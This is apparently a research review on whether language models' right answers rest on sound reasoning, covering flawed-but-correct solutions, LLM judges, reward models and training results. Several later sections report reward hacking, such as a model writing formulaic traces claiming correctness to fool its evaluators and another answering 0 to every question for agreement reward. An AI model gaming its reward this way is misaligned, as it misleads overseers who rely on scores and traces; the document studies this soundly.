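Sound reasoning from true premises can't produce a wrong answer by itself, so if a soundly reasoned answer is marked wrong, there must be another cause, such as a faulty answer key, a false document in the input, or a slip in copying the conclusion into the answer. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) labelled 237 solutions to 79 hard physics questions. They found 130 sound solutions with right answers, 24 flawed ones with right answers, 83 flawed ones with wrong answers, and no sound ones with wrong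 answers. The last result depended on first correcting the answer key, because 16 of the 99 questions they reviewed closely had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically defective.

Based on these counts, a perfect judge of reasoning that gave 1 to every sound solution and 0 to every flawed one would produce scores that correlate with correctness at 0.81. Scores with a correlation of 1 would be a worse measure of reasoning, because all 24 solutions that reached a correct answer through flawed reasoning would score high.

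### How common are flawed but correct responses?

The physics solutions came from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. About 16% of their right answers (24 of 154) had an error in the trace. Physicists annotated 174 of the solutions, and two language models debated the errors in all of them. The lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label.

Of the 24 errors, eight were in an abandoned line of thought or were corrected later, seven were in side remarks, seven were slips in calculation that didn't affect the answer, and only two undermined the argument for the answer. One question asked, in part, whether a violin's resonance frequency moves up or down when a mute is fitted to the bridge. The model correctly answered "down", but its reason was that the amplitude decreases, whereas the frequency falls because the mute adds mass.

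Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, report far higher rates on 200 new olympiad-level inequality problems. A language model checked each answer, and four more judges looked for particular faults in the steps. A solution counted as sound only if it passed every check. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Right answer | Right answer and sound steps | Share of right answers with a flaw |
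|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% | 92% |
| o1 | 62.5% | 8.0% | 87% |
| o3-mini | 62.5% | 9.5% | 85% |
| o4-mini | 65.0% | 15.5% | 76% |
| o3 | 37.0% | 21.0% | 43% |

These models are older than those in the physics study, but how each study defines a flaw probably matters more. Yeadon and colleagues counted only false statements, not omitted proofs, as errors. Sheng and colleagues also failed solutions for skipping a justification. Across 29 models, an average of 85% of solutions had such a gap, while only 7% had a miscalculation. Just over half of their problems were multiple choice with six options, so a model could often guess the answer without being able to prove it. The four step judges also made mistakes, agreeing with human labels between 71% and 96% of the time.

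Human graders have also found large differences between models. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 judges graded more than 5,000 proofs by language models. All the judges had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or been finalists in their countries' selection for it. On the competition problems that had final answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 had similar accuracy, but when a valid proof was also required, Gemini's score fell by only 8% and o3's by almost 30%. This supports the finding from Pathak and colleagues' LLM-graded comparison that equally accurate models can differ in how well they reason. Gemini's drop may be partly grading error, since Dekoninck and colleagues estimate that each judge was wrong about 5% of the time.

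#### Harder questions, more lucky answers

*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) gives an early estimate of how often a model reaches a right answer through incomplete or incorrect reasoning. Researchers inspected right answers from a 62-billion-parameter model on the MATH problems and found such reasoning in 8% of them overall. The rate was under 5% at the easiest of the five difficulty levels and 30% at the hardest. It was also about 30% among answers that lost the majority vote and were the only right one in 256 attempts.

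Arithmetic may explain much of this. Suppose a model reaches the right answer by luck in 2% of its attempts, whatever the question. On a question where it also reasons soundly to the answer in 60% of attempts, about 3% of its right answers are lucky. On a question where it reasons soundly to the answer in only 3% of attempts, 40% are lucky. Best-of-N selection can help most on questions where right answers are rare, which are also the questions where a right answer is least likely to be well reasoned.

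The type of model may matter too. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found a much higher rate of false positives, meaning correct answers reached by flawed reasoning, in general models than in mathematical ones on AIME problems, because the general models more often skipped steps or made logical errors.

#### Kinds of flaw

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen3 model with a reward that depended only on the final answer. They then classified the flaws in its solutions that reached the right answer. Four annotators reviewed the solutions.

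| Flaw | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked condition | Divides by x without checking that x isn't zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Generalising from a few cases | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3, then asserts the rule for every n | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writes the correct x = 1003 after confused steps that don't lead to it | 21 |
| Unproved assumption | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to give the largest area | 18 |
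| Harmless error | Gets x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

Stronger models then attempted 32 questions on which all of the small model's correct answers had come from flawed reasoning. The reasoning was flawed in 4 of 29 right answers from GPT-5, 8 of 27 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 from Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. These questions were chosen because they tend to produce flawed solutions, so the rates are probably well above those on ordinary problems.

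### Can judges find an error behind a right answer?

Yeadon and colleagues tested whether eight LLM judges, from Qwen3-32B to Claude Fable 5, could detect flawed reasoning in solutions with right answers. Without the reference answer, the judges on average flagged about 52% of the flawed solutions, but also about 35% of the sound ones. Their balanced accuracy on these solutions was 0.586, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Balanced accuracy here is the average of the share of flawed solutions flagged and the share of sound solutions approved.

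Individual judges differed widely from the average. Across all the solutions, including those with wrong answers, Fable 5 flagged 73% of the flawed ones and only 4% of the sound ones, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash flagged almost every solution.

Giving the judges the reference answer raised their balanced accuracy over all solutions from 0.637 to 0.796. On solutions with right answers, the cases that matter here, it barely changed, reaching 0.597. The judges flagged 24% of the sound solutions in this group and 44% of the flawed ones. Both rates were lower than without the reference answer, although the drop for flawed solutions could be chance. The prompt had warned the judges that a correct answer doesn't imply sound reasoning.

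A program that flagged every wrong answer without reading any of the reasoning would have a balanced accuracy of 0.888 over all solutions, higher than any of the eight judges achieved when they were not given the reference answer. To measure whether a judge assesses reasoning, researchers therefore need to report its results on right answers separately.

#### A false reference answer

Yeadon and colleagues also gave seven of the judges false reference answers, which shows how much judges rely on matching the reference. When the reference was a flawed solution's own wrong answer, the judges flagged the solution 66 percentage points less often than with the true reference and 39 points less often than with no reference. Fable 5's flagging rate fell from 83% with no reference to 19% with the false one. In 98 of the 177 cases where a judge had pinpointed the first error without a reference, it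 approved the solution when given the false reference.

Conversely, the judges flagged sound solutions 58 percentage points more often when shown a false reference answer that contradicted the solution than when shown the true one. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, they blamed a step before the conclusion, even though the reviewers had found no error there. A judge's explanation of where the reasoning went wrong can therefore be a rationalisation of a mismatch between the solution's answer and the reference. This can also happen in ordinary use, since reference answers are sometimes wrong.

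#### Results on mathematics

Mang and colleagues compared three automatic ways of spotting mathematics solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. They measured each by F1, which combines the share of flawed solutions a method finds with the share of the solutions it flags that are actually flawed. A process reward model scored 0.38, and Qwen3-4B with a prompt describing the flaws scored 0.55. A model trained to mark solutions from 0 to 10 against a rubric for each problem scored 0.69. Of the solutions it marked 0, 98.2% were flawed, but so were 17.6% of those it marked 10. Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, had an F1 of 0.90 against expert annotations.

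Strong judges can also assess complete proofs well. In Dekoninck and colleagues' study, GPT-5's verdicts matched the human labels for 89.3% of 292 proofs, while two human graders agreed 90.4% of the time. Giving the judges a reference solution raised or lowered their accuracy by less than five points. Dekoninck and colleagues also used o4-mini to choose among eight of its own proofs. Choosing by its verdicts or marks raised the share of valid proofs from 26% to 36%, and comparing the proofs in pairs raised it to 47%. These selection gains are in sound reasoning, which the usual best-of-N test doesn't measure.

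### DRM's own test

Wang and colleagues checked whether DRM leads to fewer correct answers with flawed reasoning in training data. They built training sets of about 6,000 samples each, selecting the samples by DRM score for some sets and by correctness for others. GPT-4o counted substantially fewer flawed but correct answers in the DRM sets for all three models.

The result is encouraging but leaves room for other explanations. The prompt stated that the answer was correct, which may have made GPT-4o more lenient, as seems to have happened with the judges of the physics solutions. Such leniency would affect both kinds of training set, so it doesn't explain the difference between them. More seriously, the main text reports no human check of GPT-4o's verdicts. In Ma and colleagues' study of proof grading, GPT-4o was the least accurate of six judges when given only the problem and the proof.

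The number of right answers with flawed reasoning can also fall because a set contains fewer right answers. DRM's main version selects responses without regard to correctness, and 78.57% of the responses it selected from Llama-3.1-8B on RewardBench 2 were right. If Wang and colleagues used this version, the count could be about a fifth lower than in a set selected for right answers, even if the reasoning were no better. The share of right answers that have flawed reasoning would be a better measure. Wang and colleagues could also avoid the problem by comparing sets made up only of right answers, which they built for a separate training experiment.

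#### The home address

Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a request for the home address of a named woman in New Zealand. One chatbot reply is a refusal, and the other gives a street address and her age. Llama-3.1-8B had to pick the better reply, and it correctly picked the refusal in both of the traces that Wang and colleagues print.

The first trace was chosen at random from those with right answers. In it, the model criticizes the refusal as unhelpful and rates the reply with the address slightly better. It then switches to the refusal because the address is unverified and might raise privacy concerns, and calls the decision close. In the second trace, which DRM selected, the model rates the refusal better on the grounds that the address is suspiciously specific and probably made up.

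Wang and colleagues say the first trace overlooks the privacy violation and the second identifies the privacy risk, but neither description fits well. The first trace mentions privacy several times, though it gives the issue little weight, and the argument in the second is mainly about accuracy. The second is more consistent, since the model never changes sides. But refusing would be right even if the address were real, so the second trace arguably also reaches the right answer for the wrong reason. If so, DRM selected the more coherent of two flawed arguments.

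### Checking the reasoning with a chess engine

In chess, an engine can check many of the claims in a trace without a judge. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this in a training method called verifiable process supervision (VPS). They first trained models on 10,000 synthetic traces to write their analysis in a fixed format. For each candidate move, the analysis covers whether the move captures a piece or gives check, how play might continue, how large the advantage is and how likely the player is to win. It ends with the model's choice of the best move.

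The format lets a program extract each claim and compare it with the output of the chess engine Stockfish. During reinforcement learning, the reward combines the quality of the chosen move with the accuracy of the claims. For example, a stated chance of winning gets full credit if it is within 0.1 percentage points of the engine's figure, about half if it is 5 points off, and none if it is more than 10 points off. The seven kinds of claim start with equal weights of about 0.14, which then shift towards the kinds that are hardest for the model. In one run, the weight for recognising checks fell to 0.05 and the weight for predicting the continuation rose to 0.24.

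The table compares VPS with training on the format alone and with further training that rewarded only the move. A trace is consistent if the model's final choice is the move it rated most likely to win.

| Model and training | Best move found | Average error in chance of winning | Consistent traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, format only | 21.2% | 31.0 points | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, move reward only | 53.4% | 45.2 points | 72.1% |
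| Qwen3-8B, VPS | 53.6% | 21.8 points | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, format only | 21.5% | 34.6 points | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, move reward only | 54.1% | 73.2 points | 31.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, VPS | 54.5% | 28.6 points | 98.5% |

Training with the move reward alone more than doubled the share of best moves found but made the analysis worse. After this training, R1-Distill-Llama-8B found the best move in 54.1% of positions, but 68.8% of its traces failed the consistency test. Both must have happened in at least 22.9% of positions, so at least 42% of its right answers followed an analysis that didn't support them. VPS was just as accurate and removed nearly all the inconsistency. Its estimates were still often far off, although the averages include a 100-point penalty for each missing estimate.

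#### Three judges at equal accuracy

Kim and colleagues also compared VPS with models that received only the move reward and never learned the format. To keep accuracy from influencing the comparison, they chose versions of each model that found the best move about equally often (50.5% and 50.7% for Qwen3-8B, and 53.9% for both versions of R1-Distill-Llama-8B). Three LLM judges, given a summary of the engine's analysis, marked the traces from 1 to 5 for relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency. The table gives the average mark with the move reward alone, then with VPS.

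| Judge | Qwen3-8B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.71 → 3.42 | 2.42 → 3.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.32 → 3.34 | 2.07 → 2.90 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.71 → 3.50 | 2.32 → 3.34 |

All three judges preferred VPS for both models. One human annotator scored 50 traces, and the rank correlations between those scores and Claude's ranged from 0.69 for completeness to 0.89 for relevance.

Part of the improvement probably comes from the format. The clarity criterion gives credit for named moves, likely continuations and numerical evaluations, which the VPS format requires whether or not the numbers are accurate. Clarity rose by 1.32 and 1.40 points for the two models, averaged over the judges. Relevance, which depends more on the position, rose by only 0.36 and 0.59. This advantage would disappear if the judges compared VPS with the models that learned the same format but received only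 the move reward. The engine's checks already include that comparison and are stronger evidence that the reasoning improved.

The researchers found a similar pattern on grade-school mathematics with a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B. After learning the format, it answered about 76% of questions correctly with either reward. With the answer-only reward, 66% of its arithmetic steps were correct and 62% of its answers matched the trace's conclusion. With VPS, the figures were 91% and 89%.

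### The trace may not be what produced the answer

All these scores rate the text of a trace. But the text may not reflect the computations that produced the answer, as Yeadon and colleagues note, citing 2023 studies by Lanham and colleagues and by Turpin and colleagues.

To test for this, Mang and colleagues made their small model output only an answer, then checked whether its 64 most likely answers to each problem included the right one. They did for 83% of the problems on which the model had written a miracle step, and for 63% of those on which its solution had other flaws. Guessing is unlikely to explain these results. AIME answers, for example, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one only 6.4% of the time. The researchers suspect that the model had memorised some answers during its initial training, but acknowledge that the evidence is only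 correlational.

A judge can spot a miracle step because the preceding lines don't lead to it. But if a model recalls an answer and then writes a valid derivation of it, even a perfect judge of the text should give the trace full marks.

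## What happens when a model is trained on the scores?

Selecting the best of several responses doesn't change the model, but training on the scores makes it write more of whatever scores well. Wang and colleagues used DRM's scores to train three models with about 8 billion parameters in two ways. In one, the model learned from pairs of responses it had written before training. In the other, it wrote new responses during training, and DRM scored them. Training on pairs improved nearly all the benchmark results. Training on new responses improved most of them, but two fell by about 12 points.

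### Learning from pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model to prefer one response to another. For each prompt in RewardBench 2, Wang and colleagues sampled 20 responses and paired the one with the highest DRM total with the one with the lowest. The loss for a pair is

−log σ(β(g − b)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x),

where g is how far the log-probability of the better-scored response has risen above its value in a fixed reference model, b is the same for the worse-scored response, and β is 0.1. At the start, g and b are both zero and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the first log-probability by 6 and lowers the second by 4, the loss falls to 0.31. The loss would also fall if both responses became less likely, as long as the worse one fell faster. An added term, the negative log-probability of the better-scored response, counteracts this.

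For comparison, the researchers built pairs by correctness, preferring a random right response to a random wrong one. The three baker responses had DRM totals of 0.73 (careful), −0.61 (lucky) and −0.12 (careless), so DRM ranks the careful response above the lucky one, although both are right. Pairing by correctness chooses at random between the careful and lucky responses as the one to prefer over the careless response, so half the time it trains the model towards the lucky response, in which two mistakes cancel.

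Training on DRM pairs raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MATH500 from 39.6% to 48.4%, while training on correctness pairs raised it to 43.4%. DRM pairs did better in 56 of the 57 combinations of model and benchmark. The table gives unweighted averages of the published scores on the 19 benchmarks, which cover code, preference judgements, mathematics, science, logical reasoning and factual questions.

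| Training pairs | Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 44.5 | 54.2 | 68.5 |
| Any two responses, random | 45.5 | 54.4 | 68.5 |
| Right over wrong, random | 46.7 | 54.8 | 67.7 |
| Best over worst by DRM | 49.4 | 57.2 | 70.9 |
| Both right, random | 45.8 | 54.0 | 68.5 |
| Both right, by DRM | 48.6 | 56.0 | 70.4 |
| Both wrong, random | 45.2 | 54.0 | 68.5 |
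| Both wrong, by DRM | 49.1 | 57.9 | 70.0 |

Correctness pairs are at a disadvantage with RewardBench 2 questions, because a guess is right half the time and a right answer is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the trace. But guessing can't fully explain why DRM pairs did better, because they also did better in 48 of 57 comparisons when the training questions came from HotpotQA, where guesses are rarely right.

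DRM also had the advantage of choosing the best and worst of 20 responses, while the correctness pairs were random. A comparison with Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, removes this advantage because it chose its pairs the same way. Its pairs gave averages of 47.0, 56.0 and 69.2, and DRM scored higher in 53 of 57 comparisons. The combination of scores seems to matter more than the size of DRM's coherence scorer, which is almost nine times as large as Skywork-Reward-V2. Pairs chosen by the coherence scorer alone gave averages of 47.4, 55.8 and 69.4, about the same as Skywork's.

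#### Learning from two wrong answers

The most surprising result came from training on pairs in which both answers were wrong. Accuracy rose about as much as with unrestricted DRM pairs, and slightly more for R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Because the model had no right answers to learn from, it must have learned something about how to write a response.

The gains in accuracy could come from better reasoning or from a habit that helps with automatic marking, which outside mathematics requires an exact match. Even training on random pairs raised Llama's accuracy on DROP, a set of questions about passages of text, from 56.9% to 61.0%. These pairs contain no information about quality, but they give the model practice in the required format. Training R1-Distill-Llama-8B on DRM pairs from HotpotQA raised its accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 66.7% to 86.4%. Factual questions can hardly have taught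 it that much arithmetic. More likely, it could already solve many of these problems and became better at finishing them in a form that the checker accepts. Having people mark a sample of the answers from before and after training would show which explanation is right.

### Scoring new responses during training

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) compares responses that the model writes during training. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes each token more probable if its response has a positive advantage and less probable if the advantage is negative. If ρ is a token's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it, and A is the advantage, training maximises

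min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

minus a small penalty for moving away from a reference model. With ε = 0.2, a common choice, a positive advantage gives no further benefit once the token's probability has risen by 20%.

Wang and colleagues compared an answer-only reward, the DRM reward, and the sum of the advantages from the two. For the three bakers, the answer rewards are 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.47. The DRM advantages are the totals already given, because DRM normalises its scores within the group. The last column is calculated from unrounded values.

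| Response | Answer-only advantage | DRM advantage | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.71 | 0.73 | 1.44 |
| Lucky | 0.71 | −0.61 | 0.09 |
| Careless | −1.41 | −0.12 | −1.54 |

The answer-only reward reinforces the lucky response as strongly as the careful one, while the sum hardly reinforces the lucky response. If all three answers were right, only the DRM advantages would distinguish the responses.

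The next table shows how much training changed average accuracy, in percentage points. Each cell gives the change with the answer-only reward, then with DRM, then with both.

| Benchmarks | Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code (4) | +3.1, +3.1, +5.0 | +2.1, +3.3, +4.2 | +0.6, +1.0, +0.8 |
| Preference (2) | −0.2, −0.1, +1.5 | −0.1, −3.9, −2.1 | +1.0, −9.4, −0.4 |
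| Mathematics (4) | +0.3, −0.1, +2.8 | +1.7, +8.5, +8.9 | +0.8, +5.3, +4.5 |
| Science (2) | −0.1, −0.6, +3.5 | +0.8, +3.0, +2.6 | −2.9, +6.5, +6.2 |
| Logical reasoning (3) | +1.2, +2.9, +3.6 | +1.9, −1.8, +0.3 | −0.4, −0.1, +0.2 |
| Factual questions (2) | −2.5, −4.4, −1.7 | +0.5, −1.3, +1.4 | −0.4, +1.4, +0.5 |
| Factual questions with documents (2) | +2.8, +2.6, +3.4 | −0.1, −8.7, −5.4 | −0.5, −0.5, −1.1 |
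| All 19 | +0.9, +0.8, +2.9 | +1.2, +1.0, +2.4 | −0.1, +1.1, +1.7 |

For the two Llama-based models, DRM alone did no better on average than the answer-only reward. Combining the two worked better than either alone for all three models, but still slightly worse than training on DRM pairs.

Qwen3-8B had the clearest gains from DRM. Its GPQA score rose from 48.0% to 57.6%, or 19 more right answers out of 198. The answer-only reward lowered that score to 43.9%. On the 2024 AIME, DRM raised the model's score from 38.0% to 46.7%.

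The same training lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on RM-Bench from 85.4% to 72.8% and on UltraFeedback from 71.3% to 65.1%. Both benchmarks test whether a model can pick the better of two replies, which is also the task in RewardBench 2, so the model became worse at the kind of task it was trained on. R1-Distill-Llama-8B lost accuracy mostly on questions about supplied text, falling from 36.7% to 24.7% on 2Wiki with documents, where each question requires several facts, and from 50.8% to 42.5% on DROP. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 33.8% to 26.3% on 2Wiki without documents. Adding the answer-only advantage reversed most of Qwen's losses, but R1-Distill-Llama-8B recovered only to 29.2% on 2Wiki with documents.

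GRPO with DRM alone lowered 19 of the 57 scores, while DPO with DRM pairs lowered one. The results table in the paper's main text covers eight benchmarks and includes none of the large losses, which appear only in the appendix.

These runs also don't test the claim that DRM works without reference answers, because the judges' input included the reference answer. The DPO runs with unrestricted pairs used no reference answers, so they support the claim much better.

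### Training on one dimension

Wang and colleagues also trained each model on pairs chosen using a single dimension. The table shows average results across the 19 benchmarks after training on RewardBench 2.

| Pairs chosen by | Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 44.5 | 54.2 | 68.5 |
| Confidence | 44.4 | 54.5 | 68.2 |
| Relevance | 40.9 | 51.5 | 70.0 |
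| Coherence | 47.4 | 55.8 | 69.4 |
| All three | 49.4 | 57.2 | 70.9 |

In training, the tuned weights beat coherence alone by 1.4 to 2.0 points on RewardBench 2 and by 1.1 to 1.6 points on HotpotQA, compared with an average of only 0.06 points in selection. With one reported run per setting, each difference in training could be partly chance, but the tuned weights scored higher in all six comparisons. The training results are better evidence than the selection results that the dimensions complement one another.

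By contrast, picking Llama's responses by relevance alone raised its accuracy on RewardBench 2 by five points, but training on the same score lowered its average by almost four. Its accuracy fell from 56.9% to 27.6% on DROP and from 50.4% to 32.4% on CRUXEval, which asks what a program will output, but rose from 39.6% to 43.4% on MATH500. DROP and CRUXEval require an exact match, while the MATH500 checker accepts equivalent answers, so the model may have started to phrase its answers differently rather than lost the ability to find them.

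The damage also depended on the training questions. Training on relevance pairs from HotpotQA slightly raised Llama's accuracy on DROP, to 58.9%, but cut R1-Distill-Llama-8B's accuracy on 2Wiki without documents from 26.2% to 7.1%. A developer who had checked only how well relevance selects answers would not have predicted any of these losses.

### Why training is a harder test than selection

A score used to select among responses only has to rank what the model already writes. Training changes what the model writes, so the score must also be accurate on text that was rare or absent when it was tested. Otherwise, the model can learn shortcuts that merely look correct, which researchers call reward hacking. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) attributes this to reward models evaluating only the surface text.

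Suppose one response in 10,000 contains a phrase that earns a top score for a wrong answer. Someone who picks the highest-scoring of 20 responses will see the phrase on about 0.2% of questions, which hardly affects average accuracy. In a GRPO run with 16 responses to each of 2,000 questions, the phrase will appear about three times. Each time, the response containing it gets a high advantage, so training makes the phrase more likely. If every round of training multiplied its odds by 1.5, it would appear in half of all responses after 23 rounds.

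DPO on responses written in advance is less prone to this, because the phrase can't become more common in a fixed set of pairs. That is consistent with one score falling in one DRM experiment and 19 in the other, although the experiments differed in other ways too. Do and colleagues also used a fixed training set when they got gains by selecting solutions for relevance and coherence. But selection isn't always safe. Liu and colleagues describe a system in which one model repeatedly judges another's revisions, and the scores can keep rising while the true quality falls.

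### Confidence that the reasoning has to justify

*CoRA*, unlike DRM, penalises confidence that the reasoning doesn't support. In its GRPO reward, C is the confidence in the chosen option, Q is an LLM judge's score for how well the reasoning supports that option, and A is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if not. The judge doesn't receive the reference answer. An alignment score T starts from 0.6Q + 0.4C and loses 0.6 times any excess of confidence over support, or 0.4 times any shortfall, with limits at 0 and 1. The reward is

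A(1 + 0.2T) − 0.2(1 − A)C − 0.1 max(C − Q, 0).

A right answer with confidence 0.95 earns a reward of 1.17 if its support is 0.90 and 1.00 if its support is 0.40. A wrong answer with the same confidence earns about −0.2 at either level of support. Correctness therefore affects the reward much more than support does. The judge's score mainly separates right answers from one another, so a model has less to gain from fooling the judge.

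The experiments used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three datasets covering mathematics, medicine and elementary science. Each training run used only 200 questions, and each test used 500. Accuracy was about the same as with an answer-only reward, averaging 0.2 points higher. The average gap between confidence and support was smaller in 23 of 27 comparisons across three judges, and all four exceptions were on medical questions. For example, when Llama 3.1 70B judged the Ministral model on mathematics, the gap was 1.7 points, compared with 4.6 for the answer-only reward. Two of the three judges weren't used in training, so the model didn't just learn to satisfy the training judge.

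A model can have a small gap between confidence and support and still be unreliable. After this training, the Gemma model answered 55.6% of the medical questions correctly, but the Llama judge gave its reasoning an average support score of 94.5 out of 100, up from 82.6 with the answer-only reward. The GPT-OSS 20B judge, which had provided the training reward, scored the same reasoning lower, at 78.7. Confidence and the Llama judge's support score differed by only 6.0 points, but the calibration error was 42.2 points.

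#### Treating unsure right answers as bad ones

He, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, build confidence into the reward model's training data instead. They collected five responses per question from each of three language models and counted an answer as certain if at least half of a larger set of samples gave it. Only responses that were both correct and certain served as good examples. The bad examples included wrong responses and correct ones the model was unsure of, on the theory that many of these are lucky guesses. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model, C2RM, on about 20,000 pairs of good and bad examples.

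They then used it to train Qwen2.5-7B with PPO, the method GRPO is based on. PPO uses a separate network to estimate how good a response is, instead of comparing a group of responses as GRPO does. The table gives average accuracy in two cases, when each reward model picks the best of five responses and after training on its scores. The two columns cover different models and benchmarks, so only comparisons within a column are fair.

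| Reward | Best of five | After PPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.61 | 46.76 |
| URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | 46.17 | 45.05 |
| Skywork-Reward-LLaMA-3.1-8B | 47.53 | 47.52 |
| Trained on correctness only | 47.43 | 48.60 |
| Trained on confidence only | 48.35 | 47.81 |
| C2RM (both) | 47.55 | 53.10 |
| Answer check, no reward model | – | 49.94 |

The confidence-only version was the best of these reward models at selecting responses, but C2RM was clearly better for training. He, Ren and colleagues suggest that the confidence-only version learned to recognise uncertain wording in the models that supplied its training data. That would help it choose between those models' responses but be less useful for training a different model. Similarly, URM scored slightly higher than C2RM on JudgeBench, a test of judging accuracy, but training on its scores shortened the average response from 195 to 115 tokens and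 left the model less accurate than before.

C2RM's average lead over the answer check is less secure than it looks, because it comes mostly from 13 more right answers on GPQA and 11 more on FOLIO, a set of about 200 logic problems. On MATH500, the answer check scored slightly higher than C2RM, at 48.8% to 47.8%, and the version trained on correctness alone scored highest, at 51.0%. The method also treats some good reasoning as bad, because a sound response to a hard question may be the only right one in a sample, and agreement between responses can't distinguish it from a guess.

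### When the reward rises and accuracy falls

The clearest record of reward hacking with a judge is in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* by Rentschler and Roberts (2026). They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on grade-school mathematics with no reference answers. After each response, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the log-probability of "Yes" as the reward. At first, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as fast as with an answer-only reward.

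When training continued far beyond that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The traces became formulaic and unrelated to the problem. Many repeated the final answer or contained the claim that "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". The evaluator tended to agree with whatever claims a trace contained, and the model learned to exploit this.

Adding evaluators didn't prevent the collapse. Rentschler and Roberts averaged the model's own verdicts with those of three other models from different developers. The reward became smoother, but the model found formulas that most of the evaluators accepted. Shared mistakes cause a similar problem for panels of judges outside training.

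A confidence reward can fail even more simply if the model learns to give the same answer to every question. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), responses earned a reward for agreeing with the majority answer. Qwen2.5-3B learned to answer 0 to every science question, which guaranteed perfect agreement. On a question about a sugar solution, its trace correctly worked out 68.4 grams before answering 0. The response received the maximum agreement score, and a judge that saw only the trace might have approved the reasoning, but the final answer was wrong.

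Training a model on scores for individual steps can also make it less accurate. Zhang, Shan and colleagues found that training on an ordinary process reward model produced long, repetitive responses whose rewards rose as their accuracy fell. Their own reward model, which ties the step scores to the final answer, avoided this.

#### What limits it

Judges that reason before they give a score seem harder to exploit. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained on the scores of non-reasoning judges showed severe reward hacking. When the training judges were reasoning models built from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, scores from a stronger judge that was not used in training also rose, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. But the stronger judge was also a language model, and Rentschler and Roberts saw one formula persuade several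 evaluators. The faster rise could therefore come from better responses or from a trick that works on both judges. Human grading of responses from before and after the rise would help distinguish these explanations.

Stopping training early also helps if the developer has enough reference answers to notice when accuracy starts to fall, but it doesn't make the judge harder to fool.

A few reference answers can be more useful as part of the reward. When Rentschler and Roberts gave the evaluator the reference answer on 10% of the training questions, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. In a training set of 7,500 questions, 1% would be 75 reference answers. A formula that earns a high score on most questions fails on these, and each failure lowers the reward sharply because the reward is the logarithm of the probability of "Yes". If that probability falls to 0.001, the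 reward is −6.9, whereas raising it from 0.8 to 0.99 gains only 0.2.

DRM's judges had the reference answer for every question during GRPO, but accuracy on several benchmarks fell sharply. One likely reason is that these judges rated relevance and general quality, whereas the evaluator in the mathematics experiment had to judge whether the answer was correct. A reference answer can keep a score tied to correctness only if the score depends strongly on that answer. Wang and colleagues don't report how DRM's scores changed during training, so it is unclear whether the models learned to exploit the judges or lost accuracy for another reason.
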